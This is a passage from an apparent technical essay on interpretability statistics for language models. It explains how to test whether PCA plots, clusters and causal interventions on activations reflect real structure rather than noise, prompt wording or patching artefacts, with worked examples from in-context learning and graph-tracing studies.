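The activations must still contain the answer, since the model computes its output from them. Suppose the model chooses A if a certain coordinate is negative and B if it is positive. If the activations are spread evenly from −1 to 1, there is no sparse region at zero, and density-peak clustering finds one cluster with an ARI of 0. If training moves the negative values to around −5 and the positive ones to around 5, the model gives the same answers with more confidence, but two clusters appear and the ARI can reach 1.

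Doimo and colleagues give much the same explanation. Activations near the boundary between two answers can be on the correct side without forming a separate peak, and fine-tuning moves them away from the boundary. In Llama-3-70B, few-shot prompts also produced clear answer clusters, which they attribute to the model's greater size and accuracy. Accuracy alone cannot be the reason, because the same model answered 75.0% of questions correctly without examples, but the ARI fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in the later layers.

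A later study, *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026), supports the contrast between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning in a setting where shared text is not a problem. Llama-3-8B learned to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes. A straight line separated the classes, which had the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The model learned from up to 200 examples of each class, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning on the same examples. Every test question came after the same in-context examples, so differences between the examples could not separate the questions into groups.

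Fine-tuning and in-context learning reached similar accuracy on new pairs. Confavreux and colleagues compared the last-token activations for all 10,000 possible pairs by cosine similarity, without a clustering algorithm. After fine-tuning, the activations from the middle layers onwards pointed in two nearly opposite directions, one for each label. With in-context examples, they stayed much more varied at every layer. The fine-tuned model was also more confident, which fits the explanation that fine-tuning pushes activations away from the boundary between the labels.

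The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B. The contrast was weaker when Confavreux and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how much the weights can change. Doimo and colleagues also used LoRA, so their answer clusters might have been even more distinct with full fine-tuning.

Confavreux and colleagues did not test whether in-context examples create subject clusters, but one of their observations is relevant to the shared-text problem. When test questions were identical to in-context examples, their activations resembled one another, regardless of class, more than the activations of new questions from the same class did. Repetition therefore affected the similarity of activations more than the correct label did.

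## How to check that the structure is real

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative, each once on its own and once after five labelled reviews. The researcher records the last-token activation at layer 16 of 32, which gives 200 vectors of 4,096 numbers. In a joint PCA, the first component explains 30% of the variance and separates the zero-shot prompts from the five-shot ones. Sampling noise, the choice of layer and the greater length of the five-shot prompts could all contribute to this separation, even though the plot looks convincing.

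Some published work describes low-dimensional structure without formally testing it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the first component explains 44–71% of the variance at key token positions. The paper acknowledges that it provides no confidence intervals or formal tests of cluster separation, and it asks readers to treat the plots as descriptive.

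### Chance

Shuffling the condition labels shows how large a difference can arise by chance. For each review, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which of its two activations to call zero-shot, then recomputes the difference between the two conditions' mean scores on the first component. If none of 999 shuffles gives a difference as large as the real labels do, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance) is 1/1,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles can be enough to get below 0.05.

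PCA doesn't use the labels, so shuffling them leaves its components unchanged. With LDA or a probe, the researcher has to refit after each shuffle. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), a study of brain recordings, reruns its whole analysis after each shuffle. A result counts in that study only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and the shuffled results don't average above chance.

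Comparing a probe with its own results on shuffled labels is safer than comparing it with a theoretical 50%, because accuracy on shuffled labels can average less than 50%. In one study, it averaged 49.1% across 40 two-way tests within participants. This can happen when the researcher holds out one prompt from a balanced set. If five of ten prompts have each label, the held-out prompt's label is the rarer one among the other nine, so a classifier that guesses the more common label will always be wrong.

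A shuffle tests the gap between conditions, but it doesn't show how much variance a component would explain in pure noise. Suppose there are 16 points, the number of words in the graph-tracing grid, and each of their 4,096 coordinates is an independent random number with a variance of 1. Each point then lies about 64 from the origin and about 90 from every other point. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) shows that such nearly equal distances between points arise under broad conditions.

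In pure noise, no direction stands out, so the 15 components left after centring 16 points each explain about a fifteenth of the variance, or 6.7%. Sampling noise spreads these values from about 5.9% to 7.5%, so a plot of the first two components would show about 15% of the variance, even though their directions are arbitrary. With 200 points, the first component of pure noise explains only about 0.75%, far below the 30% in the film-review study.

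Real activations are a harder case because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Jung and Marron's condition in effect requires the participation ratio to keep growing as coordinates are added, and it fails when a few directions dominate. If activations varied equally in 10 directions, the first component of 16 random points would explain about 27% of the variance on average. A better baseline for the film-review study would be to draw both groups from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the zero-shot activations. The first component of these samples would show what to expect if the examples had no effect.

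Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, is a way to decide how many components exceed noise. The version studied by Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, has these steps:

1. Scramble each coordinate separately across the prompts. This keeps its variance but removes its correlations with other coordinates.
2. Run PCA on the scrambled data, and repeat many times.
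3. Keep the first real component if its variance is above the 95th percentile of the scrambled first components.
4. Compare the second component with the scrambled second components, and continue until one fails.

Horn used the mean, and the 95th percentile is a later refinement. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the method does well in simulations, and when it errs, it mostly keeps too many components. Dobriban proves that it reliably selects large components in certain models but misses smaller ones. In activations, a single outlier coordinate keeps its huge variance when scrambled, so the method does not count the outlier as a pattern shared by many coordinates.

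Random-matrix theory gives a threshold without any simulation. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the smaller number, let β = m/n and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) derives the rule of keeping singular values above

τ = √n σ × √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, τ is about 96σ, while the singular values of pure noise reach about (1 + √β)√n σ, or 78σ. The threshold is higher because it is designed to recover the signal as accurately as possible, and a component just above the noise is too inaccurate to improve the recovery.

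Parallel analysis and the threshold both use a baseline in which the coordinates are uncorrelated. But a transformer's layers write to the residual stream through matrices that correlate the coordinates whatever the prompt contains, so several components will usually pass both tests even if the in-context examples have no effect.

A network with random weights is a more demanding baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar test, in which researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

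The correlations were weak, and the researchers expect them to disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's success is less likely to be chance, because even a random network gives different words different vectors. If the film-review study found a similar gap between conditions in a random network, the gap would probably come from the text of the prompts rather than from anything the model had learned.

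The paper also recommends partially trained models, networks with one block reset, and random rotations of the activations as controls. Rotations are useless for checking a PCA plot because they leave all distances and variances unchanged.

### Curves that appear in any smooth data

The researcher might next add prompts with one, two, three and four examples, and average the activations for each number of shots. This gives six points in a natural order. If each additional example moved the average by the same distance in a new, unrelated direction, the points would form a random walk. PCA would then show an orderly pattern:

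| Component | Six unrelated points | Random walk through six points | Very long random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 64.0% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.1% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.6% | 2.4% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive the values for long walks. Their argument applies when there are many more dimensions than steps, so that the steps are almost at right angles to one another. In outline, it runs as follows:

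1. The n steps are unrelated, so they have equal variance along every pattern over time, whether it changes slowly or quickly.
2. Taking the difference between successive points turns the walk back into its steps. For a wave with k half-cycles, this multiplies the variance by 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], which is close to (πk/n)² when the walk is long.
3. Adding up the steps does the reverse, so the variance of the walk along this wave is proportional to 1/k².
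4. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The score on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component's score therefore moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, while the second's crosses its range and returns. Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, plotting the second score against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components trace similarly regular shapes called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with these predictions.

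A random walk can also produce the parabola, so the shape alone doesn't show that one process grows with the number of examples and another peaks halfway. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* describes the mistake of inferring two such processes from plots of activations across layers. The random-walk baseline suits layers especially well because the residual stream is a running sum of what each layer adds.

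Averaging can make activations smooth across successive tokens, even though they are not a running sum, since each position starts from its own embedding. In the graph-tracing experiments, each class mean came from a window of 50 tokens. Moving the window forward by one token replaces only one of the 50, so successive averages are similar even if the individual activations are noise. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from smooth signals in neuroscience. Very different datasets can give similar components if they are all smooth.

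Small misalignments have a related effect. Suppose that every coordinate follows the same bell-shaped curve z(t), but coordinate i has size aᵢ and is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Its value is then approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the curve. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this calculation to explain why a single signal can produce a second component that resembles the slope of the first. Prompts could be misaligned in the same way. If "positive" is one token in some examples and a longer label takes two, the same event occurs at different positions, and an analysis by token number could show an extra component.

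Some ordered sets of activations don't behave like a random walk. If all the steps share a drift, the first component follows the drift and the others look like an ordinary walk. If each step also pulls the point back toward the origin by a fraction α of its distance from it, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the walk soon settles at a fixed distance from the origin. With α = 0.1, this takes about five steps, after which the leading components become less dominant.

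The best test is to repeat the path with different examples. A researcher could use 50 separate sets of examples, centre each path on its own mean and fit one PCA to all of them. Fifty unrelated random walks would go in different directions, so the first component would explain only about 64%/50, or 1.3%, of the variance. If the examples had a consistent effect, the paths would go in the same direction and that share would stay high.

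A turning point in the curve also needs separate evidence. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small models at successive stages of training, and treats a turn in the plot as meaningful only because it matches a change in the models' loss on unfamiliar inputs. However, a commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* argues that a Lissajous shape doesn't rule out real stages of development. In the film-review study, a turn at three examples would be more credible if accuracy also changed there.

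### New prompts, new examples and new models

A component is of little interest if it describes only the prompts used to find it. To test whether the components describe other prompts too, the researcher can fit them to 50 of the reviews and project the other 50 onto them, using the mean from the first half. Both versions of a review must go in the same half so that the test includes no text from the fit. The held-out explained variance is the share of the second half's scatter that lies along the fitted directions.

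Noise fails this test. The first two components of 16 random points in 4,096 dimensions explain about 15% of the variance of those points, but only about 0.05% of the variance of new ones. If the first component in the film-review study explained 30% of the variance in one half of the data and 28% in the other, overfitting would not be a serious concern.

Even a small number of prompts can reveal a real difference. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (Yata and Aoshima, 2015) gives conditions under which component scores correctly separate two classes. For example, if the 16 random points are split into two groups of eight and the centres are moved 32 apart, points within a group are still about 90 apart, so the groups overlap heavily by ordinary standards. But the first component's share of the variance rises from about 7% to 12%, and its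 scores separate the groups cleanly. New points from the two groups would also separate along this direction, which could not happen if it reflected only noise. A modest explained variance that persists on new prompts is therefore better evidence of real structure than a large one from a single fit.

Bootstrapping estimates how precisely the data determine a direction. The researcher draws 100 reviews at random with replacement, keeping both versions of each, and repeats the PCA. Doing this 1,000 times gives a range of absolute cosines between the new first components and the original. If the second and third components have nearly equal variance, they may swap places or mix from one sample to the next, so it makes more sense to measure the overlap of the planes they span.

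The bootstrap is less reliable for explained variance when there are few prompts. Drawing 16 points with replacement from a set of 16 gives only about 10 different points on average. A point drawn three times can give the first component nearly a fifth of the variance, even if the original points are pure noise.

Fresh data avoid this problem, and new prompts are usually easy to generate. *Structural Inference* (2025) studies small language models by applying PCA to measurements of how model components respond to changes in the data, not to activations. It repeats the analysis on 10 independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset and reports the mean and standard deviation of the results. It also shows the principal components for models trained from different random starting weights.

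For in-context learning, the examples need to be resampled as well as the questions. If 100 five-shot prompts ask different questions but all use the same five reviews as examples, a bootstrap over questions may give too narrow a range, because it doesn't account for how a different five reviews might change the activations. With 20 sets of examples and five questions for each, the researcher can resample whole sets, so that the range includes variation from the examples too.

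Clusters need a similar check. The researcher can cluster random subsets of 80% of the prompts, then use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well two clusterings agree on the prompts they share. High agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a few prompts, but it doesn't show that there are separate groups. For example, k-means with two clusters will cut a long, continuous cloud near the middle almost every time.

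Differently shaped datasets can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording give three examples, including one whose points outline a dinosaur. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations is a useful baseline because it has the same principal components but no separate clusters. If clustering samples from this Gaussian gave equally stable clusters, stability would not be evidence of distinct groups in the activations.

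Finally, the researcher can repeat the analysis in other layers and models. Neighbouring layers provide little independent evidence because the residual stream carries most of its content forward, so a gap that appears in ten successive layers may come from a single layer. Different models are more informative, but their coordinates do not correspond, so the researcher can compare the size of the gap or the similarities between prompts, but not the directions themselves.

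The direction may differ between prompts even within one model. In graph tracing, new words produced the same grid in almost unrelated directions, as neighbour mixing predicts. So before running the replication, the researcher should decide whether the claim is about a particular direction or only about the arrangement of the points.

### Choosing a layer or component by its result

The film-review study used layer 16. If the researcher chose that layer because it gave the clearest plot, the test of the gap is no longer valid. With 32 layers and 10 components in each, there are 320 components to test. Even if none were related to the condition, we would expect about 16 to reach p < 0.05. With 200 prompts and independent tests, the strongest of these 320 chance correlations would typically be about 0.2, which would have a p-value of about 0.003 if it were the only one tested.

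Ten components give 45 possible two-dimensional plots, and the researcher may also have tried several token positions, ways of averaging and numbers of clusters. A reader who sees only the best result can't correct for the number of attempts.

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here requires p < 0.00016. A shuffle test would need at least 6,399 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. This correction is also too strict when tests overlap, as they do in neighbouring layers.

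A better remedy is to repeat the choice after each shuffle. The researcher measures the gap, scaled by the spread within conditions, for all 320 combinations and records the largest. The real maximum must exceed 95% of the shuffled maxima. This accounts for the overlap between layers, because the shuffled data have the same overlap.

Alternatively, the researcher can use half of the reviews to choose the layer and component, and the other half to measure the gap. This also corrects the estimated effect size, which is usually too large at the layer where the effect looked best. Searching all the layers is reasonable in exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its recommendations because the purpose is to generate hypotheses, not test them.

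### Controls for the rest of the prompt

The researcher may now be confident that the gap between zero-shot and five-shot prompts is real, but not that it has anything to do with classifying reviews. A five-shot prompt is longer, repeats a format, and contains many words about films. A difference caused by any of these would pass every check so far, including those on held-out prompts and other models.

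The researcher can separate the causes with a series of prompts that share more and more with the five-shot prompt. To compare them on one scale, the researcher draws a line from the zero-shot mean to the five-shot mean using half of the reviews, and sets these means at 0 and 100. The average activation of each control prompt, measured on the other reviews, then has a position on this line. The results might look like this:

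| Text before the review | What it adds to the row above | Position (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Random words | Length | 35 |
| Five general-knowledge questions with answers | Format | 55 |
| Five film reviews labelled "short" or "long" | Words about films | 75 |
| Five film reviews with shuffled sentiment labels | The permitted answers | 90 |
| Five film reviews with correct sentiment labels | The correct pairing of reviews and labels | 100 |

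All the added texts should have the same number of tokens, not just of words. The last token is then at the same position in every prompt except the zero-shot one, so the random words control for position as well as length. Ovcharov's measurements with random text suggest that 35 is a realistic value for the first control.

The distance between the examples and the question also matters, because models may give recent text more weight. The researcher can vary the order of the examples and put the random words before or after them. The researcher can also change the template, for instance from "Review:" and "Label:" to a plain sentence, to test whether the gap depends on one format.

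As with the subject clusters in MMLU, drawing the examples from a large pool would rule out repeated passages as the source of the structure, but not shared vocabulary. The "short" and "long" labels help control for vocabulary because the prompts still contain film reviews but demonstrate a different task.

Shuffling labels is an incomplete control because some labels can stay correct. With three positive and two negative examples, a random shuffle leaves 2.6 of the five labels correct on average. Reversing every label leaves none correct, but it creates a consistent new task, which a capable model might learn. It is best to include both controls and report how many labels remain correct.

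With the values in the table, most of the gap would come from length, format and vocabulary, and only 10 points would depend on the correct pairing of reviews and labels. These contributions may change if the researcher adds the properties in a different order, because their effects can interact. A single line also misses movement at right angles to it, so if correct and shuffled labels differ mainly in another direction, the researcher would have to compare those two conditions directly, with a separate PCA or a difference of means.

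The researcher can compute a separate interval for the 10 points by resampling the sets of examples, and the result needs this check. If the interval ran from 4 to 16, the correct pairing would have a small but consistent effect on the activations. If it ran from −5 to 25, the researcher could not distinguish the effect of learning the task from the effect of seeing five film reviews, even if the original plot clearly separated the two conditions.

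## Whether the model uses the structure that is found

Even if noise, prompt length and wording don't explain a difference in activations between prompts with and without examples, that difference may have no effect on the model's answers. Testing whether later layers use the structure requires an intervention. In graph tracing, interventions give fairly good evidence that the leading components affect the next word the model predicts, but it is much less clear that a model can use the layout of the graph for anything else.

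### Removing, replacing and moving

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace with PCA, a probe or some other method, and let P be the matrix that projects onto it. An intervention changes the part of an activation h inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Three common interventions have the form h + P(target − h) and differ only in the target. In the table, the subspace consists of the first two coordinates and h is (3, 2, 5).

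| Intervention | Formula | Target in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | h + P(m − h) | The average activation, m = (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Replacing | h + P(h′ − h) | An activation from another run, h′ = (−1, 4, 2) | (−1, 4, 5) |
| Moving | h + P(m_j − h) | The class mean of word j, m_j = (0, 6, 7) | (0, 6, 5) |

Removing the subspace tests whether the model needs the information in it. Almost any large change to an activation does some harm, so the researcher should compare the result with a random change of the same size. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension is usually too small a change, because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of an activation's squared length. The random change therefore usually has to be scaled up, which means it adds noise rather than removing anything. The researcher should also train a new probe after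 the removal. If the probe can still decode the information from other dimensions, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model had no use for it.

Replacing the part of an activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from another run tests whether the subspace carries enough information to change the answer. Useful comparisons are replacing a random subspace, everything outside the chosen subspace, and the whole activation, which shows the largest effect to expect. The other run should also use a different question, so that the patch can't simply copy the answer, as it may have done in Tang and colleagues' test.

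Moving an activation gives a more specific prediction, because the output should fit the new position, not just get worse. The researcher needs to know how often the output would fit that position with no change to the model, and how often it would after a random change of similar size.

### Moving a word to another place on the graph

Park and colleagues tried the third intervention in graph tracing. They took the activation of the last word in the prompt and changed its first two principal components to match the average for another word on the graph. For instance, if the walk ended at "apple", they might give "apple" the plot coordinates of "sand". They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of "sand".

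They used 1,000 random prompts and moved the last word to every other position in turn. The averages were:

| Change to the last word's activation | Ring: prediction fits the new position | Grid: prediction fits the new position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

Moving two components roughly tripled the score. On the grid, at least one of the model's top three predictions fitted the new position in 95% of cases, up from 33% for the unchanged model. The unchanged model scores above zero because two words can share a neighbour.

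This is good evidence that the leading components affect the prediction. They do not contain everything the model uses, however, since adding a third component helped considerably. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the test preliminary, and they claim only that the components have some causal role.

The result does not show that the model reads a position from a map. If neighbour mixing produces the layout, the leading components are made up of the words' own vectors, so moving a word along them also changes which word it resembles. In the earlier example of a ring of 10 words, the activation for a word contains its own vector with a weight of 1 and the opposite word's vector with a weight of 0. Moving the first two components to the opposite side changes these weights to 0.28 and 0.72. An induction head receiving this activation might copy what followed the opposite word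 in the prompt. The prediction would then fit the new position even though the model had only copied a transition.

### How a patch can work through an unused pathway

An intervention can also change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised this problem, which they called an "interpretability illusion", and illustrated it with a tiny network. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) analyses that network in detail.

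The network has three hidden units. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

Now suppose that a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

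1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch looks completely successful because the output is exactly what the run with input 5 would give, but the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The first unit determined the size of the change, and the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run, passed it on to the output.

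Removing the same direction would not expose the mistake. If the inputs are 1 and 5, the average activation is (3, 0, 3). Removal turns the two activations into (2, 1, 1) and (4, −1, 5), and the output is 3 in both cases. The outputs match only because the removal makes the second unit nonzero, which cancels the signal in the third, but the network would seem to need this direction to tell the inputs apart.

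The risk is greatest when a researcher chooses directions for their effect on the output. Distributed alignment search, a method from Wu, Geiger and others, does this by training a subspace until patching it produces the desired answers. PCA would be safe in this small network, because the activations vary only along (0.71, 0, 0.71), and patching that direction gives the genuine activation (5, 0, 5). PCA offers less protection in a language model. When Park and colleagues moved two components, the rest of the activation still came from the original word, and that combination may never occur in an ordinary run.

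Wu and colleagues accept the arithmetic but reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, which a good method should find. They also argue that the test Makelov and colleagues proposed can reject a correct explanation. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, and counts the direction as illusory if patching the second part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction.

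Wu and colleagues apply this test to (0, 0, 1), the direction of the unit that carries the signal. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, while their calculation for that part gives only 1.8, so the correct direction counts as an illusion by this test.

The figure of 1.8, however, comes from projecting onto the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of only 0.45, whereas a projection normally uses a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the supposed illusion disappears. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original implementation does rescale, and they expect this to make the effect larger, but in this network it removes the effect. The rescaled test also does poorly, because the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) passes it too. Since the network has a single output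 number, the output depends on only one direction, and patching that direction always succeeds.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from real models. Makelov and colleagues looked for illusory directions in GPT-2, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary, whose name the model has to supply. GPT-2 solves this task 91.6% of the time, but patching the directions found in its MLP layers produced the intended change of answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on the change in the gap between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues see 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they report about 85% in their own work on another model.

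So it is unclear how common the problem is in language models. The small network still shows that a successful patch does not identify the pathway a model normally uses. A sensible precaution is to check which parts of the activation transmit the effect to the output, and whether those parts vary in ordinary runs.

### Immediate and delayed predictions

Even if the layout influences the next word of a walk, the model may be unable to use it for another purpose. Lepori and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on the four open models in which they had found the layout. They call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response.

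In Lepori and colleagues' first experiment, the model always had to name a valid next word, but the walk appeared in one of two places. In the immediate condition, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, so the prediction came directly after the last word. In the delayed condition, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. For each model, graph and condition, they chose the prompt length at which distances between activations best matched distances on the graph. They then tested 1,000 random assignments of words.

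The models reliably named a valid word in the immediate condition but did poorly in the delayed one. The layout was about equally clear in both, if anything slightly clearer in the delayed condition. Extending the prompts to 1,500 words did not help.

As in Arditi's experiments with disabled induction heads, a clear layout was not enough for accurate predictions. The gap would be expected if the models rely on copying in the immediate condition, which may not have required the layout. In the delayed condition, the last token is a formatting token, so the model must first retrieve the final word of the walk and then look up its neighbours.

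### A rule defined on the hidden graph

Lepori and colleagues' second task, adaptive world modelling, makes copying harder. The prompt contains a walk, followed by examples of an unstated rule such as "move two steps down". If one column of the grid reads "lamp", "river", "cloud", an example would pair "lamp" with "cloud". The two words are not neighbours on the graph, so the walk never moves directly from one to the other. The model must then apply the same movement to a word that the examples left out.

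All four open models did poorly. The best results were about 40%, on the 4 by 4 grid with rules of one or two steps, and simple strategies would do almost as well. For the one-step rule, guessing a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt gave six examples, which together with the question use 13 of the 16 words. A model that guessed among the three unused words would also be right a third of the time.

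Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to learn the rule from the examples by running a control that replaced the walk with a list of every word and its coordinates. Accuracy rose sharply, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 by 4 grid, so it is unlikely that the examples were too few or too confusing. However, the control does not isolate the use of the layout, because written coordinates also turn the task into a text search, which language models do well.

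Lepori and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy of the activations for the same words in two parts of the prompt, the walk and the examples of the rule. The energy was higher in the examples, so the layout of the activations was less faithful to the structure there. They conclude that the models do not carry the learned structure over to the new task. However, attention heads could in principle retrieve the structure from the walk when the model answers, without first copying it to the words in the examples.

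No intervention on the activations tested whether the models use the layout, so "inert" is an inference from their poor answers and the energy values. A model could use the layout and still fail at a later step. Either way, these models form a recognisable layout and mostly can't answer simple questions about it.

### Closed reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four closed models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words or, for line graphs, 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

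These models did better than the open models on lines, where some reached reasonable accuracy on one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so the rule was not the obstacle here either.

Lepori and colleagues also asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. The descriptions often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, because an answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling all the models the size of the grid and that the examples link one position to another improved their accuracy on the rule, but left it well short of perfect.

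The effect of written reasoning was inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when its reasoning was limited to 128 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially when predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on its activations instead of a faulty chain of reasoning, but nobody outside Google can access the activations to check this.

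### Worked examples from other graphs

The models may have failed because the prompt doesn't indicate that the walk is relevant to the rule. Lepori and colleagues added three completed examples of the whole task, and the models still did poorly. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that up to 32 such examples helped substantially.

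Each demonstration contains a walk, several word pairs that illustrate the rule "two steps to the right", and a final question with its answer. The prompt then presents a new walk with its own pairs and question. "Zero-shot" here means that the prompt has no completed demonstrations, although the new task still includes its pairs. The words are names of fruit, and each demonstration assigns them to the graph differently, so the model can't copy their positions from an earlier one.

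Matsutani and colleagues mainly studied three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They used three rectangular grids, a triangular grid, and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). The walks were short, at 48 to 80 words. To limit copying, they left out questions whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the question word in the walk.

Accuracy rose as demonstrations were added, then gradually levelled off, in every model and on every graph. In most experiments, the demonstrations used a graph of the same shape as the question's, but accuracy also rose in a separate test where the demonstrations used only graphs of other shapes.

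A large part of this gain comes from ruling out candidates. On the 4 by 4 grid, the six pairs and the question again leave only three unused words, and a model can learn from the demonstrations that the answer is always one of these. Matsutani and colleagues checked this by shuffling the order of the words in the final walk, which destroys the information about the graph. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with a shuffled walk as with a real one.

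Elimination does not fully explain the results, because answers that fell within the three remaining words were correct more than a third of the time, and more often with demonstrations than without. The effect was clearer in newer closed models. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and all three closed models did clearly better with real walks than with shuffled ones. These results weaken the earlier impression that language models can't use such structure, but the strongest evidence comes from models whose activations the researchers could not examine.

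### The layout moves but does not become clearer

Matsutani and colleagues then asked whether demonstrations improve the model's layout of the final graph. They trained a linear probe to place each word in two dimensions, or four for the torus, so that neighbours on the graph are close together. The probe gives words u and v a probability of being neighbours equal to

σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

where z_u and z_v are the words' positions, β is a learned constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They scored the probe by how often it rates a random pair of neighbours as more likely than a random pair of non-neighbours. Guessing gives 0.5.

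If demonstrations made the layout clearer, this score would rise and the Dirichlet energy of the final walk would fall. Neither changed much. What changed was the plane in which the probe found the layout. These are the averages over five random seeds for the smallest Qwen3 model on the 4 by 4 grid:

| Measure | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
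| Probe score, 16 demonstrations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Zero-shot probe applied to 16-demonstration activations | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Overlap of planes, zero-shot and 16 demonstrations | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Overlap of planes, 16 and 32 demonstrations | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Random planes would have an overlap of about 0.0008. The planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations nearly coincide, so fitting noise is unlikely to explain why the zero-shot plane differs so much in the later layers. The plane moves only partially, however, since a probe trained on zero-shot activations still decodes the layout from the 16-demonstration activations much better than chance.

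Two other measurements suggest that demonstrations change how the model treats the walk. With more demonstrations, the words in the final task's example pairs matched the graph more closely, but the words in the walk did not. In the middle and later layers, the position that produces the answer also paid relatively more attention to the walk and less to the pairs. Both changes are consistent with demonstrations leading the model to draw on the walk when it reads the rule. Neither shows that the model uses the layout, because the walk also contains the individual transitions, which it could use instead.

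### The shot vector

To describe the overall movement, Matsutani and colleagues define the shot vector. It is the average difference between a word's activation in the final walk with demonstrations and its activation in the same walk without them:

s = average of (h_few − h_zero)

where the average covers all the words and all the test prompts. They measured the angle between s and the plane of the layout as

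θ = arccos(‖Ps‖ / ‖s‖)

and found that it was close to 90°. In their account, demonstrations shift the activations at nearly right angles to the layout, into a region from which later layers can read it better.

The angle itself is weak evidence, because almost any vector would give the same result. The smallest model has 2,560 dimensions, and a plane contains on average 2/2,560 of a random vector's squared length. The square root of this is 0.028, or an angle of about 88°. Similarly, Matsutani and colleagues found that the shot vector is nearly at right angles to the task vector, but two random vectors would be too.

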